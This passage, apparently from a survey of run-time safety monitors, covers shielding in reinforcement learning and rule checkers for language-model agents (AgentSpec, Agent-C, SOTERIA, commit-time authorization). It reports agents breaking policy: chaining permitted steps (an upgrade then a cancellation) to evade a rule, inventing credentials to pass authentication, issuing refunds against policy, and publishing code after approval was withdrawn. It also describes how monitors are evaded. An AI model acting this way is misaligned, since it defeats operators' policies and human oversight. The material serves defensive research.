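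In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) dealt with this problem for controllers that learn by trial and error from rewards. One of their examples is a controller that learns to run a hot-water tank cheaply. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the inlet valve is open. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

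Suppose the tank contains 94 litres, the valve has been closed for a while, and the controller is about to open it. A monitor that checks only the next second allows this, because the level can reach at most 96 litres in that time. The table continues from there, assuming the level rises as fast as possible.

| Seconds since the request to open | Level in litres | Option | Highest level a second later | Next-second check |
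| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 94 | open the valve | 96 | allow |
| 1 | 96 | keep it open | 98 | allow |
| 2 | 98 | keep it open | 100 | block |
| 2 | 98 | close it | 98 | block, because the valve has been open for only two seconds |

After two seconds the monitor has to block both options, although each of its earlier decisions followed the rules. The mistake was to allow the opening at 94 litres. In three seconds the level can rise by 6 litres, so at *L* litres the valve may open only if

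$$L + 3 \times 2 < 100,$$

which in whole litres means at 93 or below. The same reasoning applies near the bottom. A closed valve stays closed for three seconds, in which up to 3 litres can flow out, so it may close only at 4 litres or above. These are the limits that Alshiekh and colleagues report for their monitor.

### The safety game

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to find such limits for the tank. To find them for any system with finitely many states, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the system and its environment. At each turn, the environment chooses what happens, such as how far the water rises, and then the system chooses an action. The system wins if it never reaches a forbidden state. The winning region, *W*, is the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does.

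A computer finds *W* by elimination. It starts with every state that breaks no rule. It then removes any state where the environment can make a move after which no action by the system leads to a remaining state. Removing a state can make others fail this test, so the computer repeats it until no more states are removed.

In the tank, an early round removes the state "98 litres, open for two seconds" because the valve has to stay open for another second and the level could reach 100. The next round removes "96 litres, open for one second" because the environment can turn it into the state just removed. The state "94 litres, closed for a while" stays because the controller can leave the valve closed. But the monitor must forbid opening the valve there, since that could lead to a removed state.

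Alshiekh and colleagues call a monitor built in this way a shield. For a state *g* and an observation *l*, it permits the actions

$$\{a : \delta(g, l, a) \in W\},$$

where δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) is the state that follows if the controller takes action *a*. If the system starts inside *W*, the shield always has at least one action to permit, so it never reaches a dead end. Their game for the tank has 602 states, most of them in the winning region. The computer solves the game in advance, so that at run time the shield only has to look up its answer.

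### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. A preemptive shield acts before the controller chooses, giving it a list of safe actions to pick from. At 94 litres with the valve closed, the list contains only "keep it closed". A post-posed shield acts after the controller chooses. It passes a safe action on unchanged and replaces an unsafe one, so a request to open the valve at 94 litres becomes "keep it closed".

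A preemptive shield suits a controller that can adapt to a changing list of safe actions. In the paper's model, the environment does not change while the controller chooses from the list. In a real system it might, and a slow controller could pick an action that is no longer safe, which is another check-to-use gap. A post-posed shield checks the action the controller has chosen. It also works with a controller that has finished learning and was never designed for a shield.

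When a shield replaces an unsafe action during learning, the designer must decide what reward the controller gets for the action it chose. A penalty teaches the controller to avoid unsafe actions but doesn't guarantee that it will stop choosing them. If the controller gets the replacement's reward instead, it doesn't learn to avoid them. In both cases the shield has to stay in place after learning ends. The controller can also rank several actions and let the shield take the first safe one, which keeps the result closer to the controller's preferences.

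### The model behind the shield

A shield needs a model of the environment. The model can be coarse, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do. The tank's shield uses only limits on the flow, and the controller learns about the heater and its energy costs. If the inlet pipe delivers 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 102, and the tank overflows even though the shield worked as designed. The construction counts the game as won once the environment does something outside the model, so the guarantee no longer covers what follows.

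The shield also blocks actions that would have done no harm. Over three seconds the level may rise by 6 litres or not at all, so opening the valve at 94 litres is often harmless, but the shield always forbids it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the shield's model. A more accurate model would therefore allow more actions. If engineers could show that at least half a litre always flows out each second, the level could rise by at most 4.5 litres in three seconds, and the shield could allow the valve to open at 95.

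Some of the run-time checks that Dantas and colleagues surveyed look only a few steps ahead instead of solving the whole game. In the tank, three steps are enough because a switch never commits the valve for longer than three seconds. If the valve had to stay open for ten seconds, the level could rise by 20 litres, and opening it at 80 would be too risky, but a three-second check would still allow it at 93. Solving the safety game determines how far ahead to look, but it requires a model. For an agent that sends emails, the model would have to describe how people might reply, and to be safe it would have to allow for almost any reply.

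## Rules evaluated at every tool call of a language-model agent

Builders of language-model agents can rarely compute a shield, so most write rules by hand for particular actions and check them each time the agent proposes one of those actions.

A language model only produces text. To let it act, developers give it tools, which are functions such as refund(account, amount). When the model writes "refund(4417, 150)", an ordinary program called the agent framework reads the text, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next call or a reply to the customer.

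Models don't reliably follow rules that developers put in their instructions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, gave models a shop's policy that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked for a PayPal refund, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the refund tool with the PayPal account. The framework can stop such a call whatever led the model to write it, because no money moves until the framework runs the function.

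### Trigger, predicate and enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a small language for such rules. One of their examples has these parts:

- trigger: the agent is about to transfer money;
- predicate: the recipient is not a verified family member;
- enforcement: ask the user to confirm.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send 100 dollars to her son, Bob. The model writes a transfer to his account. AgentSpec intercepts the call before the framework runs it, finds that it matches the trigger, and evaluates the predicate. The son is a verified family member, so the predicate is false and the transfer goes through. A month later, the model mistakenly picks the account of the user's colleague, who is also named Bob. Now the predicate is true, and the user can refuse the transfer. But if the predicate compares only first names, it is false for the colleague too, and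 he gets the money.

A change in the surroundings, such as the start of rain, can also trigger a rule, as can the end of the agent's task. A rule with several predicates applies only if all of them are true. Besides asking the user, the enforcement can end the task, run a fixed action, or return the problem to the language model for another attempt.

If no rule matches a call, AgentSpec lets it run. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended blocking by default instead, and a rule can do this for a single tool. Wang and colleagues wrote a rule that stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything outside a list of objects that may get wet. The list includes houseplants but not laptops. The rule therefore protects laptops even if nobody thought of them in advance, but a rule against destructive commands covers only the commands its author thought of.

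The researchers tested hand-written rules on three agents. The code agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and proposed to run a program 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79 percent. The paper reports over 90 percent, which fits its figures if one excludes two categories in which the rules flagged none of the 58 programs. Those 58 programs did not contain the requested bug. Most of the other misses involved side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged 3 of 25 programs. The researchers also judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. All the instructions were risky, so the test doesn't measure how often these rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

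The household robot was given tasks in ten hazardous categories. Without rules, it carried out up to 79 percent of the tasks in a category, and with rules it carried out none. One rule, about pouring, stopped 96 of the 250 risky cases. With the rules, the robot's success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.

The driving agent ran on Apollo, Baidu's software for self-driving cars, and complied with traffic law in all eight scenarios. AgentSpec enforces the driving rules by changing the car's settings, for example to increase the distance to a vehicle ahead. The rules and the scenarios both came from one earlier project on repairing driving errors, so the result mainly shows that AgentSpec can express and apply those rules.

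Evaluating the predicates took about 3 milliseconds for the code agent, whose runs averaged 25 seconds, and 1 millisecond for the robot, whose runs averaged 10 seconds. The delay is much longer if checking the rule requires waiting for a person or another call to a language model.

One approved call can also have many effects. For the code agent, AgentSpec inspects the text of a Python program when the program starts. The running program can then delete files and send messages without a further check.

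### Rules about the order of calls

Some rules depend on what the agent did earlier. Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C to handle these rules by keeping a trace of the session. Each entry holds a tool's name, its arguments, the relevant facts from the database just before the call, and the output.

One of their rules is that a shop's agent must authenticate a customer before it reads an order. If the agent reads order *o* at step *t*, the rule requires

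$$\exists\, t' < t:\ \text{call}_{t'} = \text{authenticate}\ \wedge\ \text{output}_{t'} = \text{owner}(o).$$

The last condition matters because a customer could authenticate as herself and then ask about a neighbour's order. In one test, a customer gave an order number and asked to return a camera. An agent monitored by DynaGuard, which uses a language model to judge each action, read the order and disclosed its details without authenticating the customer. Agent-C finds no earlier authentication in the trace, so it blocks the call until the customer gives an email address that belongs to the order's owner.

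Agent-C translates the rule and the trace into logical formulas. A solver, a program that decides whether formulas can all be true together, then determines whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy the rule. If none could, Agent-C refuses the call. A rule such as "close every file you open" is not a safety property, so opening a file always passes this test. Agent-C checks for open files only when the model tries to end the session, and if it finds one, records that the session ended in error.

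Agent-C checks each call before the tool runs, while the model is still generating its output. With an open-weight model, whose internal probabilities are accessible, Agent-C checks the type of each argument as it appears and runs the solver when the call is complete. If the solver finds a violation, Agent-C erases the text back to the tool's name and has the model generate another call. Companies that sell access to closed models do not expose all of these probabilities, so with those models Agent-C discards the whole response and prompts the model again, which costs more.

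A check-to-use gap remains between reading the database and running the tool. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the tools' data, but a shop that runs two copies of its agent violates this assumption.

Agent-C is a monitor that uses a solver to block every tool call that breaks the encoded policy. Its test benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service at a shop and an airline, where the agent works with a database and a second language model plays the customer. With Agent-C, the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept to the policy rose from 77.4 to 100 percent, and the share of tasks it completed within the policy rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open-weight model, completed 25.5 percent of the shop tasks within the policy without a monitor, 37.4 percent with AgentSpec and 53.3 percent with Agent-C. The 100 percent follows largely from Agent-C's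 design, and it does not cover anything that the developers left out of the encoding.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent got around a rule using steps that were each allowed. The airline in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, lets passengers cancel only if they booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, they are insured, or they have a business-class ticket. A customer asked the agent, GPT-5.4-mini, to cancel two bookings. It upgraded one to business class and then cancelled both.

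The policy allows upgrades and allows business-class tickets to be cancelled, so a monitor that checks only the current call and booking would let both steps through. To block the cancellation, the monitor needs to know which class the passenger held before the session began. He and colleagues count the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit, but their formula for cancellations requires only an earlier lookup that shows business class. An agent could apparently upgrade the booking, look it up again, confirm that the passenger hasn't flown, and cancel without violating the formula.

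The benchmark scores a run by comparing the final database with a target, and it gave this run full credit, so whoever wrote the target may well have considered the upgrade legitimate. People have to settle a disagreement like this before a machine can check the rule.

Tools that seem unrelated can also cause harm in combination. Suppose a shop's agent is allowed to correct a customer's email address and to send a password-reset link to the address on file. Someone who persuades it to change the address and then send the link can take over the account. A rule that blocks reset links for a day after a change of address would prevent this, but only if somebody thinks of the combination. The airline agent has 15 tools, which gives 225 ordered pairs and 3,375 sequences of three. Most are harmless, and nobody is going to review them all.

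Designers can sometimes avoid the list by basing the rule on the result. The refund limit works this way, so an agent gains nothing by splitting 600 dollars into six refunds. For the cancelled ticket, a similar rule would limit how much a passenger can get back, calculated from the original booking.

### What a block does to the task

When a call is blocked, the agent has to find another way to complete the customer's request or explain why it can't. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do this in 2,970 runs of τ-bench, using two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest of three setups, the framework ran every call immediately. In the other two, the same model also planned each step and acted as a verifier that could reject a call and give a reason. One verifier's prompt included the airline's or shop's policy rules, and the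 other's had only general guidance.

In one case, the airline agent tried to change a flight before identifying the customer, and the verifier rejected the call. The agent responded as intended, asking for a passport number or an email address and postcode, and then completed the task. Such recoveries were rare, with agents succeeding after a blocked call in almost none to about 21 percent of runs, depending on the model and the task.

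Much of the low success rate was due to weak models, though. Agents succeeded in 21.3 percent of the runs without rejections or technical errors, compared with 18.7 percent of the runs with rejections alone. The rejections may have lowered the success rate by a few percentage points, but most of the runs that had them would probably have failed without them.

The more serious result is the rate of safe success, meaning that the agent reached the right final database without any violation. For GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, this rate was zero without a verifier and 0.6 percent with the policy verifier, while success of any kind stayed at about 21 percent. Sah and colleagues also report that the verifier intercepted 94 percent of this model's non-compliant calls in the shop, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.6 percent unless the 94 percent leaves out many violations. The framework let a call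 through after three rejections, but this happened in only 28 runs across the whole study.

The arrangements with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). The separate planning step accounts for some of the increase.

Checking calls can also raise an agent's success rate. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) replaced the model as verifier with four short functions, called gates, that read the database and allow or reject a call. They tested the gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the tools run almost any well-formed call. For example, the cancellation tool cancels a booking even if the policy forbids it, and returns no error. In 78 percent of the agent's failures without gates, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported a problem.

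With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave nearly the same gain. The gates rejected at least one call in 26 of the 50 tasks. Success rose by 19.2 percentage points on those and by 5.0 points on the rest, where the change could be chance. Together these make up the total:

$$\frac{26}{50}\times 19.2 + \frac{24}{50}\times 5.0 \approx 12.4.$$

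Blocking can raise success because some tasks require the agent to leave a booking alone, and a forbidden cancellation makes the final database wrong. In one such task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Across several models and settings, agents with gates solved it in all 16 attempts, and agents without gates solved it at most once in 16. But in another task, the agent repeatedly received the same rejection and failed every time.

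Soteria, which He and colleagues built, gives the agent a plan to return to after a tool call is blocked. A language model first writes the plan as a small program with branches. One plan looks up a booking, calculates how old it is, and cancels it if it is less than a day old. Software for mathematical proof then examines every path through the plan. It rejects this plan because no path checks whether the passenger has already flown, and the model gets up to eight more attempts to repair it. During the run, a monitor checks each call against the same rules. The agent can depart from the plan, but if the monitor blocks a call, the agent still has the list of remaining steps.

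The software checks the plan before the agent acts, and the monitor checks each action as the agent takes it. The monitor covers cases where the software could not fully verify the plan or the agent departs from it. Checking the plan can also guarantee that every successful path includes a required later step, such as reading a file back after writing it, whereas the monitor can only detect at the end that the step is missing.

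On 207 tasks with four models, Soteria's average success was 1.7 times that of the best competing method, and the researchers counted no violations. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0 percent of the airline tasks, compared with 56.0 percent with the best alternative. In the shop tasks, the same model without a plan often found the customer, the order and the product but then handed the case to a human, while with a plan it identified which change to make.

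These figures need some care because He and colleagues count a task as a success only if the run satisfies their own formulas, and Soteria blocks every call that would break them. For Gemini 3 Flash on the airline tasks, adding the monitor to a verified plan raised success from 38 to 62 percent, but the share of tasks completed, whether or not the run followed the rules, stayed at 62 percent. On a set of file and office tasks, Opus completed 30.2 percent without safeguards and 18.6 percent with Soteria, although only 11.6 percent of the unguarded runs both completed the task and followed the rules. When the researchers repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer attempts at planning, Soteria averaged 50.8 percent and AgentSpec 48.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Soteria also wrote a new plan after every customer message, which raised the cost of an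 airline task with Opus from about 32 to 80 cents.

| Work | What evaluates the call | Model and tasks | What counts as success | Without the check | With it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sah and colleagues | the same language model | GPT-OSS-20B, shop | right database, no violation | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Reddy and colleagues | four functions that read the database | GPT-4o mini, airline | right database | 29.6% | 42.0% |
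| Kamath and colleagues | a solver | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop and airline | task completed within the policy | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| He and colleagues | formulas, after a verified plan | Claude Opus 4.6, airline | task completed, no violation | 52.0% | 88.0% |

Part of the disagreement comes from how success is defined. If success requires only the right database, the first row becomes 21.2 and 21.5 percent. If it also requires compliance, a monitor can raise the rate just by turning successes that broke the rules into successes that followed them.

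The effect of gates also depends on the tools. Reddy and colleagues also tried gates in the shop, where many tools already reject forbidden calls. Success fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent. The drop could be chance, though a bug in a gate explains much of it.

The outcome also depends on what the agent does after a rejection. A strong model with a verified plan has another action to try, while a small model with a one-line criticism often repeats itself. Reddy and colleagues note that their gates return a reason with each rejection, and that they have not separated the effect of the reason from the effect of the block.

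### The text of a call and its effect

All these monitors check a call before it runs, but the rule is about what the call does. In one of the shop conversations that Sah and colleagues recorded, a customer was reluctant to give personal details. GPT-OSS-20B then looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted this as authentication. The conversation would have satisfied a rule that only requires an authentication call before anything else. Such invented or ungrounded details appeared in 93.7 percent of that model's runs in the shop.

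Agent-C's rule is stricter because it requires the authenticated person to own the order. But it accepts any email address, even one the model made up. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that allows an identifier only if an earlier tool call returned it. A customer's email address comes from the conversation, so the gate would also have to accept identifiers from there. It could then confirm that the customer typed the address, but not that the address belongs to them.

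Another difficulty is that a program can produce the same effect in many ways. A rule against deleting files might search a program's text for the command "rm". But the program can delete a file with a Python function, or join the letters "r" and "m" while it runs, so the command never appears in the text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing how data moves through a program would make their checks more accurate.

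For simple calls, the framework can convert each action to a canonical form, a single standard way of writing it, before evaluating the rules. It might convert every amount to cents, every customer's name to an account number, and every file name to a full path with all its links followed. The framework then has to run the converted call, because the tool may interpret the original text differently. Even then, the owner of a directory can change a link after the conversion, as in Bishop and Dilger's attack. No such conversion works for programs in general, because no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs do the same thing. The alternative is to run the program with restricted permissions, so that the operating system blocks a forbidden deletion however the program attempts it. But the operating system works with files, so it can't enforce a rule about refunds.

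A tool can also do more than its description mentions. For example, a tool for changing a delivery address might also send the customer's phone number to a courier. A rule against sharing phone numbers will not trigger on a call that contains only an address. Soteria has a contract for each tool, stating what must be true before the call and what will be true after it. A language model drafts these contracts from the tools' descriptions and people check them, so an effect missing from the description can easily be missing from the contract. At run time, Soteria compares the tool's result with the contract and aborts the task if they disagree. This comparison happens after the tool has acted, and a tool that shares the phone number but returns the expected confirmation will pass it.

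Developers who have a tool's code can analyse it for everything the tool writes or sends. This analysis has the same limits as for any large program, and it is often impossible when another company runs the tool and can update it at any time.

Checks against the database avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on what the customer or the model claims. If a customer insists that she booked this morning, the gate still reads last week's date from her booking record. But this only works for facts in the database. The airline lets insured passengers cancel for health reasons, and its records show who is insured but not who is ill. The gate can therefore check the insurance, but somebody has to believe the passenger about the illness or ask for a doctor's note.

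### Writing the rules and finding their errors

People wrote most of the rules in these experiments by reading a policy and encoding it. For Soteria, a language model wrote a first draft, and the researchers went through the policy clause by clause to correct the draft. This took a few hours for each benchmark and produced between 24 and 41 formulas. The researchers still found wrongly encoded and missing rules when they audited the results.

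Wang and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's o1 language model could write the rules without such corrections. Its rules caught 87 percent of the risky programs. For the household robot, they report that 96 percent of flagged actions were dangerous and that the rules caught 71 percent of all dangerous actions, although another passage gives the share caught as 96 percent. For the car, the rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

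The errors varied. Some rules for the code agent protected only the system files that had appeared in the model's examples. When given the vague instruction not to pour liquids with unsafe results, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water the plants. One driving rule limited the speed in fog or rain, but only in the fast lane. Another made the car stop abruptly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the car's following distance.

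A mistake in a deterministic rule recurs every time the rule applies. Reddy and colleagues compared each call their gates blocked with the benchmark's correct solution. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 cases, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate was right in 2 of 42 cases. A team that looked only at the overall gain of 12.4 points would have kept both gates.

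An airline with real passengers has no list of correct solutions to compare against. It can have staff review a sample of blocked calls to find false blocks. To find missed violations, it has to either examine the calls that the monitor allowed or attempt forbidden actions to see which get through. Sah and colleagues did the former with a script that searched the logs. The monitor should also record its own failures. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open, meaning that a call goes through if its gate crashes, and only a log entry shows that the call wasn't checked.

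Rules can also need revision when the agent's underlying model changes. Reddy and colleagues chose four gates using GPT-4o mini and then applied them to GPT-5.2. Its success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 percent in one unrepeated experiment, but it did worse than before on three tasks where gates rejected tool calls.

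## Approvals that lapse or change meaning before the action

Some actions need a person's approval, which can lapse after an agent reads it and before the agent acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an approval to deploy software, prepares the deployment and sends the request later. Before the agent sends the request, the approver withdraws the approval. The artifact (the packaged software) has not changed, so a version check passes and the change goes live without authority.

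The version check worked as designed, because it is meant to catch changes to the artifact. Here, unlike in the Unix file race, the permission changes while the artifact stays the same, so a service that checks only the artifact will report success.

### Seventeen flaws that vendors have fixed

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, the public notices in which a vendor describes a flaw and its fix. Thirteen concern OpenClaw and the other four concern Cursor and Claude Code, all products in which a language model runs commands and edits files. In every case, the product did something lasting that the approval or policy in place did not cover.

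In five cases, something changed after the approval and before the action ran, but the product still acted on the old approval. The change was in a script, in the program that a command's name referred to, in the target of a link, in a configuration entry or in the operator's policy.

In the other 12 cases, the approval had never covered what the product executed, so a shorter gap between check and use would not have helped. Sometimes the user saw only part of the command. Sometimes the product saved an approval too broadly, so that consent to one command later covered the same program with other arguments, or the same command in another folder. Vendors classified four of the five cases where something did change as time-of-check to time-of-use faults, but none of these 12.

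Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. The rules excluded forged approvals and actions that ran with no approval. The collection can't show how common these flaws are, and most of its advisories come from one product.

The problem also occurs without a language model. Jenkins (2024), which makes server software that builds and tests programs automatically, disclosed that users could rerun an earlier build after approval of its script had been revoked. The corrected version blocks these reruns. The flaw did not affect builds whose scripts had never been approved.

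The agent frameworks LangChain and OpenHands can pause an agent until a person approves its pending actions. After approval, the frameworks run the actions without rereading the approval policy or the state of any outside system. OpenAI's framework looks up a decision tied to the particular call and its arguments. This guards against a changed call, but not against a change in the facts behind the approval.

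### Five conditions at the commit point

Santos-Grueiro's proposal is commit-time authorization. An action may take effect only if at least one complete justification for it holds at the commit point. A justification can have five parts:

- a live grant: an approval that nobody has withdrawn and that has not expired;
- current premises: the facts behind the approval, such as the version of a support ticket, still hold;
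- completed dependencies: the steps that had to come first, such as a review, have finished;
- an exact binding: the approval covers this very action, including its target and content;
- an eligible path: the run or branch of the workflow that sends the request may still act, for instance because nobody has cancelled it.

Write *c* for the exact action, *C* for the set of justifications the agent presents, and *G*, *P*, *D*, *B* and *E* for the five conditions in the order of the list, all evaluated at the commit point. The action may take effect only if

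$$\exists J \in C:\; G(J) \wedge P(J) \wedge D(J) \wedge B(J, c) \wedge E(J).$$

Every policy must require a grant and a binding, and its author decides which other conditions apply. Of the 17 flaws, Santos-Grueiro assigns 13 to the binding, 3 to the premises and 1 to the grant. None involves dependencies or the path, so the evidence for those two conditions comes from constructed tests.

Commit-time authorization would have stopped the three flaws in the premises only if somebody had listed the script's contents, the program's location or the link's target as a premise. Listing too many premises causes false blocks. In one set of tests, the policy tied each approval to the version of a whole ticket, so the service refused writes after somebody changed a field that the agent never read.

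### Why one justification has to meet every condition

Suppose an agent needs a manager's approval to close a support ticket. One manager reads version 7 of the ticket and gives approval 3. The customer then adds a message, which creates version 8. A second manager reads version 8, gives approval 4, and later withdraws it.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ticket version the manager read | 7 | 8 |
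| Is the grant live? | yes | no |
| Is the premise current? | no | yes |

Neither approval permits closing the ticket. But suppose the monitor checks the conditions one at a time, and accepts evidence for each from any approval:

$$\big(\exists J \in C:\; G(J)\big) \wedge \big(\exists J' \in C:\; P(J')\big).$$

The monitor lets the agent close the ticket because approval 3 is still in force and approval 4 covers the current version of the ticket. But the manager who gave approval 3 never saw the customer's new message, and the manager who gave approval 4 no longer agrees.

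The monitor also should not refuse as soon as it finds a lapsed approval. If the second manager had left approval 4 in place, the agent could properly close the ticket even though approval 3 was stale. CommitGate, the monitor that Santos-Grueiro built, therefore checks the justifications in order and selects the first complete one.

To prevent mixing, each service that supplies evidence includes the justification's identifier in what it signs, and the monitor rejects a justification whose parts carry different identifiers. This works only if the services are trustworthy. If the approval service itself pairs approval 3 with version 8, the monitor cannot detect it. Mixing of this kind has so far appeared only in tests that Santos-Grueiro constructed, and none of the 17 advisories describes it.

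### Checking inside the write

A manager can withdraw an approval just after CommitGate decides, so the service that makes the change has to check again, in the same indivisible step as the change. If approvals and tickets share a database, one transaction can check that the ticket's version is 8 and approval 4 is live and, if so, close the ticket, with no other write in between.

Santos-Grueiro tested each option on 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised actions across three small services. With no check, all 12 unauthorised actions took effect. A separate recheck of the resource just before the write stopped 3 of the 12, but missed every case in which the change came after the recheck. A full check inside the write stopped all 12 and let the 12 authorised actions through. The full check had the same results with or without CommitGate, which adds an earlier refusal and a message about what evidence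 is missing.

### Reserving an approval that another service holds

A ticket service cannot lock an approval that belongs to another service. In tests with two services, Santos-Grueiro kept the ticket at version 7 and changed only the approval, so a version check inside the write let the action through every time. Rechecking both services just before the write caught an approval that somebody had already replaced, but missed one that lapsed after the recheck.

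Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use reservation. The approval service checks the chosen justification and issues a signed permit for one exact action on one version of the ticket, with an expiry time and a number that works only once. The ticket service verifies the permit and uses it up in the same transaction as the write. It still checks the ticket's version number in that transaction, so the ticket can't change between the check and the write. However, the manager can still withdraw the approval after the permit is issued and before the write happens.

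That gap has a known limit. Suppose a reservation lasts one second and each service's clock may be wrong by up to 5 milliseconds. If the approval service's clock runs 5 milliseconds fast, it sets the expiry time 5 milliseconds too late. If the ticket service's clock runs 5 milliseconds slow, it recognises that time another 5 milliseconds late. The agent could then use the permit 1.01 seconds after the approval service issued it. For a lifetime τ and a clock error of at most ε, the limit is

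$$\tau + 2\varepsilon.$$

Withdrawing an approval does not stop the action while the permit is still valid. In one test, the approval service issued a permit at tick 10 of a simulated clock, with expiry set for tick 12. Somebody revoked the approval at tick 11, but the permit still worked at tick 12 and failed only at tick 13. A completed dependency or an eligible path can also lapse in the meantime without cancelling the permit. An organisation that needs withdrawals to take effect at once has to make permits cancellable or have both services commit together, which is a task for transaction systems.

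A shorter permit lifetime reduces the exposure but causes false blocks. When 16 requests arrived together for different tickets, about 95 to 97 percent finished within a lifetime of 100 milliseconds on cloud machines, and nearly all finished within 300. With an inefficient client that ran all 16 workers in one program on a desktop computer, the median request took 342 milliseconds to use its permit, and almost none finished within 100. When the 16 requests were for the same ticket, only one could succeed, however long the permits lasted, because the first write changed the version and made the other 15 permits useless.

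On average, CommitGate's initial decision took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than that of a simpler program that performed the same checks and issued the same reservations. The whole path took less than one millisecond longer. A shop that has no reservations today would add far more than a millisecond, because the whole path took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, but a language model needs much longer than that to write the request.

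### What agents do when an approval lapses

The check inside the write would matter less if agents reliably noticed lapsed approvals. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do by running five language models on 18 tasks involving small services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each run, usually after the agent had prepared its request, the test withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent got no signal in some runs, a factual notice in others, and a tool for looking up the current status in the rest.

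The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the agent completed the task without authority on a service that did not check. Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests under a policy on cyber risks that also covers harmless security work.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
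| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

The first column partly reflects what the agents could find out. In 22 of the 36 runs, none of their tools would have revealed the change, so even a careful agent would have gone ahead. In the other 14, rereading the facts would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of them without authority, and Gemma completed 13.

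A notice helped every model, but only if it arrived in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it. The status tool helped mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model that used it in most runs.

LangChain's approval step shows a person the proposed write and the current state, waits for an answer, and then runs the write. If the ticket changes while the person is deciding, the model has no chance to notice because it gets no turn before the write runs. In 23 such runs across the five models, LangChain applied all 28 approved writes after the facts behind them had changed. Even an approver who reads every request carefully cannot prevent this if the screen shows old facts.

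An agent can also invalidate its own approval. All five models put two writes in one message, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write created version 8, so the approval for the second lapsed. LangChain applied the second write anyway, whereas the protected service refused it.

Ordinary success tests do not reveal these violations. Santos-Grueiro ran three tasks from τ-bench and revoked the agent's access to the account just before its first change. Four of the five models still completed all three tasks, and the official scorer, which checks only the database, gave them full credit.

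### Publishing code after a withdrawal

A more realistic test used the coding framework OpenHands. Agents had to fix old bugs in Requests, a Python library, test their work and publish it to a production branch. Each model attempted two bugs twice each, for a total of four runs per condition. Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs, mostly because they ran out of steps, so the results below are for GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5.

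With a valid approval, the three models published to production in all 12 runs. When the test silently withdrew the approval and the service checked only the code's version, they again published in all 12 runs, this time without authority. The published code passed the tests each time, so testing the code could not have caught the violation.

When the service also checked the approval in the same step as the publication, it blocked every production write. The agents then published to a staging branch in 11 runs and stopped in one. Staging had its own approval, and the agents' instructions were to use staging if they lost the production approval, so the result shows that they can follow a prepared fallback after a refusal. None of them looked up the approval's status before first trying to publish.

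### What the proofs and tests assume

Santos-Grueiro wrote a mathematical model of commit-time authorization and checked proofs about it with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. The main result is that every action the service accepts has a complete, current justification at the moment it takes effect. The proof assumes complete mediation, an atomic check and a policy that lists every relevant fact. Some results also assume honest services, unique identifiers, unforgeable signatures, and clocks that are accurate to within the stated error. The proofs do not cover crashes, policy changes, or whether the Python programs used in the tests match the model.

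The tests of the protected services recorded no unauthorised actions, but the main study's design guaranteed this result. The service and the oracle (the program that labels each action as authorised or not) apply the same rule, so the oracle would label as authorised any action that a faulty rule let through. For the LangChain tests, Santos-Grueiro wrote the oracle without using CommitGate's code, and it agreed with the service on every attempt, but the policies came from the same person. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Santos-Grueiro also built most of the services tested.

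### Boundary-State Control

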